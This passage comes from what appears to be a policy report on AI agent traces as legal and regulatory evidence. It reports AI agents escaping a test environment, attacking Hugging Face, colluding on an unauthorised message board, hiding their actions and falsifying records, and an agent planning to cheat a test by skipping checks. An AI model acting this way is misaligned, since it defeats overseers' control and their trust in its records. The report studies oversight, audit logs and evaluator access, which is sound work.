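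A US shop that routinely deletes its traces after 30 days would usually face no penalty for losing one before anyone complained. Once it received a lawyer's letter, it would have to stop the deletion, but sampling might already have discarded the relevant trace.

#### The ChatGPT logs

On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, US judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even conversations that users had asked it to delete. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) explains that she considered it too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI. A few days later she refused to reconsider, and again put off the question of whether a sample of the logs might be biased. Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI then called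 the order an "unprecedented" violation of privacy.

In October 2025 the judge approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, but the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those. Judge Wang ordered it to produce 20 million conversations instead, and a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) dates his ruling to 5 January 2026 and quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance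 of the logs. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI objects to the demand but says it has complied.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

These orders concern what a chatbot wrote, and the case does not depend on who authorised an agent to act. But a court could treat agent traces the same way, and traces with content capture on also contain emails from people who never used the agent. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company with agents would also need to be able to pause its sampling and filters.

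### Traces and the proposed rule on machine output

A party that obtains a trace must then persuade the court to admit it as evidence. An existing US rule lets a qualified person certify that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results, so that person often doesn't have to testify. An engineer could certify the refund trace this way, though she might have to explain the missing span.

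In August 2025 the committee that drafts rules for the federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same evidence from a human would require an expert. The output would have to pass the same tests as expert testimony, which require sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

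Most of a trace would probably fall outside this rule, because reporting that a call started at 10:04 and lasted 0.9 seconds takes no expertise. An AI model's written conclusion that the payment agent had confused pence with pounds would be different, since that is the kind of opinion an expert gives. OpenTelemetry's evaluation event could contain a similar opinion if another model had labelled the refund as wrong. A lawyer might therefore have to separate plain records from machine opinions within a single trace.

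### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous.

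The complaint treats the attack as OpenAI's own. About 700 agents took part, but the state does not try to show which agent did what, or which employee's instructions each was following. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and controlled the tests, so a delegation field would do little to show which company is responsible. Logs could be much more useful for showing what OpenAI knew. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

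Much of the dispute is about access to records. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. According to the complaint, OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27.

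OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who says the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The spokesperson also says every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

If the state's account is right, OpenAI refused to hand over what it had, and better trace fields would not have changed that. A court can order OpenAI to produce more. The state also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, so both sides may have reason to dispute how many incidents there were and what the records of each one show.

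### Whether liability leads companies to record less

A company that knows its traces may be used in court has a reason to keep fewer of them. A court can counter this by holding missing records against the company, but how well that works depends on why the records are missing.

| What the company did with the trace | EU product liability claim | US federal civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it but refuses to disclose it | Court presumes a defect, which the company can rebut | Court can order disclosure and punish a refusal |
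| Deleted it after expecting a claim | Depends partly on national rules | Court can make up for the loss, with harsher measures if the company meant to hide it |
| Deleted it routinely before then | Nothing to disclose | Usually no penalty |
| Never recorded it | Nothing to disclose | Usually no penalty |

Suppose a supplier of medical agents faces 100 claims, and complete traces would clear it in 40. If patients had to prove every defect and could not do so without traces, the supplier would do best to record nothing and win all 100. If courts presumed a defect whenever the trace was missing, and the supplier had no other way to rebut it, the supplier would lose all 100 claims without traces but only 60 with them, so it would want to keep them.

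Current law gives that second result mainly when the company has the trace and refuses to hand it over. A supplier that never recorded the text of its agent's tool calls has nothing to withhold. It would still face some risk in the EU, because a patient may be able to rely on a presumption of defect when technical reasons make the defect excessively difficult to prove. But she would first have to show that a defect was likely, which is harder without the trace.

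Companies also have their own reasons to keep records. Their engineers need traces to find faults, so few are likely to switch tracing off altogether. A shop that wants its £4,752 back from a supplier needs evidence of what the supplier's agent did. These reasons are weaker for the most revealing part of the record, the text of prompts and tool calls. Engineers can find slow or failed steps without that text, and OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default. A company worried about lawsuits could follow the standard exactly, leave content capture off and cite privacy as its reason, perhaps sincerely.

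Courts could respond more firmly to missing records if the law specified what a company should have recorded. A judge cannot easily penalise a shop for omitting a field that nobody required. If the law required shops to record the amount, currency, recipient, authoriser and limit for every refund, omitting any of them would be a breach, and the judge could hold it against the shop without deciding whether it had meant to hide anything.

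## What outside investigators and regulators need

California is trying through the courts to get OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Over the summer, OpenAI voluntarily let three outside researchers read a large share of them. The researchers' inquiry is the best-documented case of outsiders using records to work out what a group of AI agents did.

OpenAI was testing these agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, and had not deployed them to customers. The Dublin shop's records would look different, but an outsider would have many of the same difficulties reading them.

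### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain how they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they reported problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits, of which they estimate they used about $400,000.

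The agreement with OpenAI set seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the question about the test and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 after allowing for overlap. OpenAI also handed over the contents of the board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

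Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, one person would need about 180 years to read them all full time. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked what they could by hand. These AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and ran about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators never caught it lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

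To estimate how much of the agents' message-board activity they had, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. Nearly all the messages came from agents whose transcripts they held, but most of those transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts also contained some falsified records.

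### What standard traces would have made easier

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so on their second visit the investigators worked out a way to estimate them. Every span in an OpenTelemetry trace has a start and end time, so with such a trace the investigators could have seen from the first day which agents acted before a message appeared and which acted after.

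The times recorded by different machines do not always agree, though. Pustozerova and colleagues list delays and inconsistent clocks among the problems of recording incidents in systems that run in several places at once. If the shop's clock ran two seconds ahead of the payment company's, the payment company would seem to have received the £4,800 request before the shop sent it.

Traces would also have helped join the records. When an agent uses a tool to post a message, standard instrumentation emits a span with the agent's trace identifier. If content capture was on, the span would also contain the message, and a simple search could match that message to its author. Some gaps in the transcripts arose because an agent's isolated environment had restarted. Programs usually send their spans to separate storage every few seconds, so a restart should lose only the latest ones.

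Even with traces, the investigators would have had to match text and times to link the agent that wrote a message to the agents that read it. Programs pass on a trace's identifier only where developers have built that into the connection between them, and OpenAI had never meant these agents to communicate.

This could have saved the investigators a lot of work. They spent part of their second visit asking how OpenAI had put the data together, and they revised their report heavily after each return.

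### What traces would not have changed

The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. A few weeks earlier, METR had argued for inquiries that search the training data. According to The Decoder, it also suggested that the most in-depth inquiries remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

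The investigators also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it. A trace can show what that model did in July, but only running it again can show whether it would do the same with different instructions.

The dates also mattered, because agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page account covers the attack, what came before it and the days after. The outside investigators did not see the account before publication, and checking it was not part of their remit.

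OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. They could state whether redactions had removed anything important, and they reported that nothing important was missing except where they had marked it, but readers cannot check this themselves.

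More orderly records would have reduced the reading only a little. With standard spans, a short program could have counted how many agents contacted an outside website each hour, without an AI model to interpret the records. But to learn why the agents did so, the investigators had to read their reasoning. OpenTelemetry's format for captured model output stores reasoning as free text, so someone would still have had to read it.

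The agents also communicated in places that the main records did not cover, including services outside OpenAI. The investigators believe these messages were a small minority of the relevant ones. An outside service keeps its own records, if it keeps any, and OpenAI's choice of trace format would not affect those records.

### Objections to the terms, and METR's defence

Some critics refused to call the inquiry independent because OpenAI chose the dates, could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) instead treats the inquiry as a test of the idea that people can use AI to counter a rogue AI, and concludes that the idea "came up short".

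METR defends the terms in a footnote, where Wijk and colleagues write that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They admit that these concerns affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with sharing more data when asked, while its own investigation was still under way.

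METR had worked under tighter terms in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post (METR, 2026). In August, OpenAI's stated right covered only non-public information. The return visits also more than quadrupled the number of transcripts, so METR's cooperative approach produced better evidence. But the critics' main point, conceded in the footnote, is that investigators who need a company's goodwill for the next case have a reason to go easy on it in this one. An authority with a legal right to the records has much less reason to do so.

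### Five ways for a regulator to see the records

If an authority suspects that the shop's agent for ranking job applicants is rejecting people because they are over 50, it could obtain the evidence in several ways.

| Form of access | What the authority would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records on request | Ask the shop for the traces of particular applicants | The shop may have discarded them, or may leave some out |
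| On-site inspection | Visit the shop, look through its systems and question staff | Needs skilled people for days or weeks |
| Standing feed | Receive every trace, or a regular summary, without asking | Collects a lot of data that nobody will ever need |
| Queries run at the firm | Send the shop a program and receive only the answers | Depends on the shop running it on complete, unaltered records |
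| Third-party holder | Look up the traces at an outside body that stores them | Somebody has to pay that body and protect its data |

Requesting traces from a company works well for individual complaints. If a rejected applicant complains, the authority needs one trace and perhaps a few others for comparison. A common format is most useful to an authority that sends such requests to a hundred companies, because its staff can read every reply in the same way.

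An inspection is better than a request for files when the authority does not yet know what to ask for. The three investigators at OpenAI spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. If they had only received the files, they might not have found out what was missing.

A standing feed can reveal a pattern before anyone complains, as the Consolidated Audit Trail already does for US share trading. For agents, the shop could send a weekly count of applicants and rejections, and the authority could ask for the traces behind any sudden change. The feed would not have to include the text of every conversation.

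The OpenAI inquiry also included a small example of a query run at the firm. OpenAI extracted the message board from a dataset of about 20 million entries, of which the investigators held only 1.2 million. They examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that those entries did not look like deliberate messages. They did not need to take the data away to reach this conclusion, but they had to rely on OpenAI's copy.

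At the shop, the authority's program might compare the rejection rates for applicants over and under 50 and return only the two percentages, so no CV would leave the shop. If every company used the same field names, the authority could send them all the same program. OpenTelemetry has no field for an applicant's age, so the authority would have to specify one. A dishonest company could still edit its records before running the program, but tamper-evident logs would let others detect the changes.

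EU financial law offers a model for the third-party holder. Companies that trade derivatives have to report the trades to private firms called trade repositories, where regulators can look them up. Many companies already send their agents' traces to an outside monitoring vendor, which could play a similar role. But the vendor is paid by the company it monitors, so a law would have to require it to keep the records and answer the authority's requests even if the company objected.

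For most companies, queries and requests seem like the best place to start, because they take few resources and leave personal data where it is. An authority could save inspections for cases where the answers are inconsistent or implausible. A standing feed seems justified only for a few kinds of action where harm spreads quickly, such as automated trading.

### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

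The AI Act relies mainly on requests and inspections. Under Article 21, an authority that gives its reasons can require the provider of a high-risk system to give it access to any of the system's logs that the provider controls. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access, remotely where appropriate, to the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. They can demand source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other checks have proved insufficient.

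A 2019 EU regulation on checking products also gives these authorities general powers to arrive unannounced, enter business premises and take samples of a product to test. The AI Act lets them carry out some of these checks remotely. A large company that gives them incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from the companies that make them and, if those are not enough, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. People with the same skills as METR's staff could then examine a model under the Commission's legal powers. Pustozerova and colleagues add that when one company provides both an AI system and the model underneath it, serious incidents go to the AI Office rather than a national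 authority.

These powers have gaps. Article 21 covers only the logs of high-risk systems, so an authority could not use it to get the trace of the kettle refund. The payment company is neither provider nor deployer, so the authority would probably need a financial regulator's help to see that company's half of the record. It is also unclear how far the AI Office's powers extend to a model that a company has only tested internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face case.

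Even for the applicant-ranking agent, the right to see logs covers only logs that exist. If sampling had removed an applicant's trace, an inspector could ask why but could not recover it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have started to give outsiders access for longer than a few days. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It shows that material to the evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

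Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was made public. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster.

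METR had the right to say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, though they still cannot check the reasoning. Without the right to disclose the omissions, they might have assumed that the report contained all the important evidence.

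#### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and will have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work.

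Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, describes the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

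In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

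OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

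#### How far invited evaluators can replace a regulator

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be inside a company while it develops a model. It points out that outside tests usually take place on a finished model shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo would gain from more embedded evaluation, but it is right about the timing, because the main model in that incident was never meant for release.

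Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators have too little access, too few resources, or no influence on decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because he thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of his criticism. But Anthropic can still ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do with its supervisor.

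Several rival companies have trusted the same invited evaluator with their secrets, an advantage that national authorities may lack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had to leave out this kind of wider pattern.

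These programmes cover the companies that develop the most advanced models. No one will place six researchers for four months in a business that only uses agents, such as a Dublin shop. For the many businesses like this, an authority will have to rely on the records they keep and a legal right to see them.

### What limits access

#### Personal data

The GDPR allows a company to hand over personal data when a law requires it, but the authority should ask only for what it needs and must protect what it gets. Testing the ranking agent for age bias by collecting traces might require the CVs of 2,000 applicants, most of whom have never complained, whereas a query run at the shop would give the authority only two percentages.

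Some investigations require reading the text itself. To find out why the agent rejected a particular woman, the authority has to read her application and the model's replies, which she will usually want it to do. The references from her former employer are more awkward, because he never agreed to let an official read his comments. The authority could ask the shop to remove his name first, and request the original only if necessary.

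Voluntary access is harder to reconcile with data protection than access required by law. If the shop invited a group like METR to read its traces, it would need its own legal ground for sharing them, and the fine for sharing them without one can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This was less of a problem in the OpenAI inquiry because the agents were working on test problems, not customers' requests.

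#### Trade secrets

EU trade secrets law lets other laws require companies to disclose trade secrets to an authority that needs them for its work. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authority to keep them confidential. A supplier could not refuse to show the authority the instructions it wrote for the ranking agent just because they were valuable, but it could expect the authority not to publish them.

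Secrecy therefore restricts what the public learns more than what the authority sees. The same was true of the voluntary inquiries, in which OpenAI's investigators read unredacted transcripts and METR's team at Anthropic saw the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the report. But an authority can also act on secret evidence, for example by ordering a company to correct its system, while METR can only publish its conclusions and hope that someone acts on them.

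#### Storage and analysis

Storing text is cheap. If the kettle refund's trace and all its text were 50 kilobytes, a shop with 1,000 refunds a day would produce about 18 gigabytes a year. Keeping that year's records would cost less than 40 cents a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for bulk cloud storage. Monitoring vendors charge far more because they also index the data for fast searching. A shop could keep recent traces with a vendor and move older ones to cheap storage until the legal period ends.

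Costs rise quickly with more complicated agents. If the 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry averaged five million tokens each, they would take up about 26 gigabytes and still cost less than a dollar a month to store. But the investigators used about $400,000 of computing to analyse the transcripts and the message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. An authority would gain very little from such records without a budget for analysing them.

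#### Staff

The AI Act requires each EU country to give its authorities enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection and cybersecurity. People with these skills are scarce, and AI companies can pay them more. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators.

For the OpenAI inquiry, three specialists spent six days on site, plus writing time, and answered seven questions about one week of activity. A full investigation of the kind METR wants would take much longer, so even a well-staffed regulator could complete only a few a year.

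Most cases will be closer in size to the kettle refund, whose record has six spans and a few pages of text. An official who knew OpenTelemetry's field names could read it in an hour, without needing an AI model to summarise it. But if every company sent records in its own format, the official might spend the first day working out which column held the amount.

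## What a standard trace cannot show

An official who reads the kettle refund's trace learns only what the shop's software recorded. OpenTelemetry could add some of the missing information as new fields. Some is in another company's files, and some will exist only if a law requires someone to record it. Other questions about an incident can't be answered even with a complete list of the agent's steps.

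| What is missing | What could supply it |
|---|---|
| Age of the notes in an agent's memory, units, limits, delegations | New fields |
| Agents that emit no telemetry | A legal duty to keep records, and a way to find companies that ignore it |
| Proof that nobody edited the record later | A tamper-evident log with outside witnesses |
| Steps that the record omits or misstates | Records from model suppliers, payment companies and banks |
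| What made the model act as it did | Replaying the incident, in part |
| Harm that appears later or across many companies | Long-term follow-up and combined data, in part |
| What a careful company would have done | Evidence from outside the incident |

### Details that a new field could hold

Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture how fresh an agent's memory is. An outdated note that an agent reads at step 3 can cause a failure at step 18. Suppose the refund agent stored a note in January that the payment agent accepts amounts in pence, and the payment agent's supplier switched to pounds in June. A date field next to the note's text would help an investigator see why the refund agent sent `4800`.

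Fields could also hold the unit of every amount, the authorised limit and the delegation behind each action. Newer proposals have similar omissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's seven minimum items for an audit record include the action the agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. A refund record that met this minimum might not show who received the money or how much. Engineers could add these details in one release, though companies would then have to update their instrumentation.

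### Agents that leave no record

Adding a new field to the standard doesn't help with software that emits no telemetry. A rival shop could build its refund agent on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and run it without tracing on its own computer, where no model supplier would see its requests. If an authority collected traces from every shop in Dublin, it would get none from this one and couldn't use them to distinguish it from a shop with no agent.

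Rao and colleagues quote a participant in NIST's workshops who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". They also describe staff who use AI services on their personal accounts even though their employer provides an approved tool. If the refund clerk pasted a customer's email into her own chatbot, the shop's traces would not show it.

Surveys suggest that companies often lose track of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, found that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The survey had 418 respondents, and Token Security, which sells products for controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The 82% is also a share of organisations, so a company with one forgotten script counts as much as one with hundreds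 of unknown agents.

Gravitee (2026), another vendor, commissioned a survey of 750 technology executives and estimates from it that large firms in the US and UK run 3 million agents, 47% of which are neither actively monitored nor secured. The executives were presumably guessing to some extent, because their firms don't actively monitor those agents.

Better evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an academic study that documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twelve gave users no way to monitor usage, or only notified them when they reached a usage limit. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions and visible reasoning. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

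The index also covers eight kinds of safety information for each agent, such as test results and protections against misuse, but 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. It relied on public documents and correspondence, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may have better records than it suggests. Some platforms have added trace exports since then, as Anthropic did in October 2026.

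None of these figures gives the share of agents with traces good enough for an investigation. A standard could not raise that share by itself, because nobody has to use it. The AI Act's logging duty will not apply to the rival shop either, because refund agents are not high-risk systems.

### How to prove that nobody edited the record

Even when an agent has full tracing, the company under investigation usually holds the record. It could change an amount from £4,800 to £48 before handing the trace over. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such a change.

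The first component is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a record. Anyone with the record can repeat the calculation and get the same hash. Changing one digit in the record produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second record that produces the original hash.

Next, the shop links its entries by putting the hash of each entry into the next. Suppose the kettle refund is entry 500. If the shop edits the amount, the refund's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 501, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. The shop could still recalculate every later entry, because it owns them all. An outsider would notice only if they had kept a copy of the latest hash from before the edit.

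Checking one entry this way means recalculating everything after it, which is slow in a log with a million entries. A tree of hashes shortens the work. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, from a project that keeps public logs of websites' security certificates, explains the tree with four records. A program hashes each record, hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, then hashes those two results into a single top hash, so a change to any record changes the top hash.

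To prove that record 3 is in the log, the shop needs to supply only the record itself, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The checker works upwards from these and compares the result with the top hash. A proof takes two extra hashes in a log of four records, three in a log of eight, and one more each time the log doubles. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a record is in a log of a million.

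In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach designed a tree in which the resources needed for each operation grow this slowly. *Right to History* (2026) cites their result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. The tree also protects privacy, because the shop can prove the kettle refund's place in the log without showing the authority any other customer's refund.

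The last step is to add outside witnesses, because a dishonest shop could keep two trees, one with £4,800 and one with £48, and show each to a different person. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts this defence, requiring several independent witnesses to sign each new top hash before anyone accepts it. The witnesses could be auditors or a regulator, and they would need to see only hashes, not customers' emails. If they signed only once a day, the shop would have up to a day to rewrite an entry undetected.

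### Why an unedited record can still be wrong

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. It notes that a stored hash proves only that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. It does not prove that the record is true or that anyone authorised the action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar proposal, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but expressly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

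Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a coding harness. A harness is the code that passes messages between a model and its tools and records what happened. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made aider falsify the record in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times because aider had calculated the hashes from the false record.

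Records can be wrong without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran another harness, SWE-agent, unmodified, and in 19 of 28 runs the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had tried to make. When the model sent several calls in one reply, for instance, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps were uncommon overall. In total, 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would have misled a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

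Even an official who read the kettle trace closely could easily miss a step that the shop's software had left out. The researchers changed one thing in each of 115 records and asked AI models and human volunteers whether anyone had altered a given record. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. The volunteers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

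Dai and colleagues also used AI models to review 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. People re-checked some of the study's other findings, but not this one.

### Comparing the refund with other companies' records

Dai and colleagues' solution is to keep a second record from outside the harness. Theirs logged every message to and from the model and the processes that ran on the computer. They compared the two records to find what the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the outside log, and what it had invented or changed, which appeared only in the harness's record.

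In the strictest test, the comparison rules were fixed before the records were created. The method found 64 of 66 alterations, and its search for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were all short programming jobs, so the method might do less well on agents that run for days or handle payments.

Copies of 708 calls retrieved from the model supplier's own records all matched the outside log exactly. A model supplier that keeps such copies could therefore expose a company that had rewritten its log.

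The payment company's record is the obvious second record of the kettle refund. Suppose an authority compares the two companies' lists of refunds for one day, matching refunds by payment reference.

| Problem with the shop's record | What the payment company's record shows | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| The shop changed £4,800 to £48 | A refund of £4,800 | The amounts conflict |
| The shop deleted the refund | One refund more than the shop lists | An entry is missing |
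| The shop invented a refund to satisfy a complaint | One refund fewer than the shop lists | Nobody paid the customer |
| The shop named the wrong clerk | A refund of £4,800 | Nothing, because the payment company never knew who ordered it |

A mismatch between two records does not always show who caused it. In an example by Zhao, a company's signed log lists three emails that its agent sent to outsiders, while the server that handles all outgoing mail lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

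Zhao also proves that it takes less evidence to refute a claim than to support it. If the shop says that a person approves every refund, one confirmed refund without approval refutes the claim. To support it, an authority needs independent records that would reveal any unapproved refund. The payment company's list would not be enough if the agent could also issue store credit, because store credit would not go through that company.

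Outside records could help find agents that nobody instrumented, but only if the recipients of the agents' requests can tell that an agent sent them, and often they cannot. According to Staufer and colleagues, only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, and six identify themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from.

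Some actions leave no record outside the trace. If the shop's applicant-ranking agent leaves a woman off its shortlist, no payment company, bank or mail server has a record of the interview she did not get.

### Whether written reasoning explains the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Investigators want this text because it can reveal an agent's plans. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed that it planned to cheat in a test by skipping some of the checks on its code. But the written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer.

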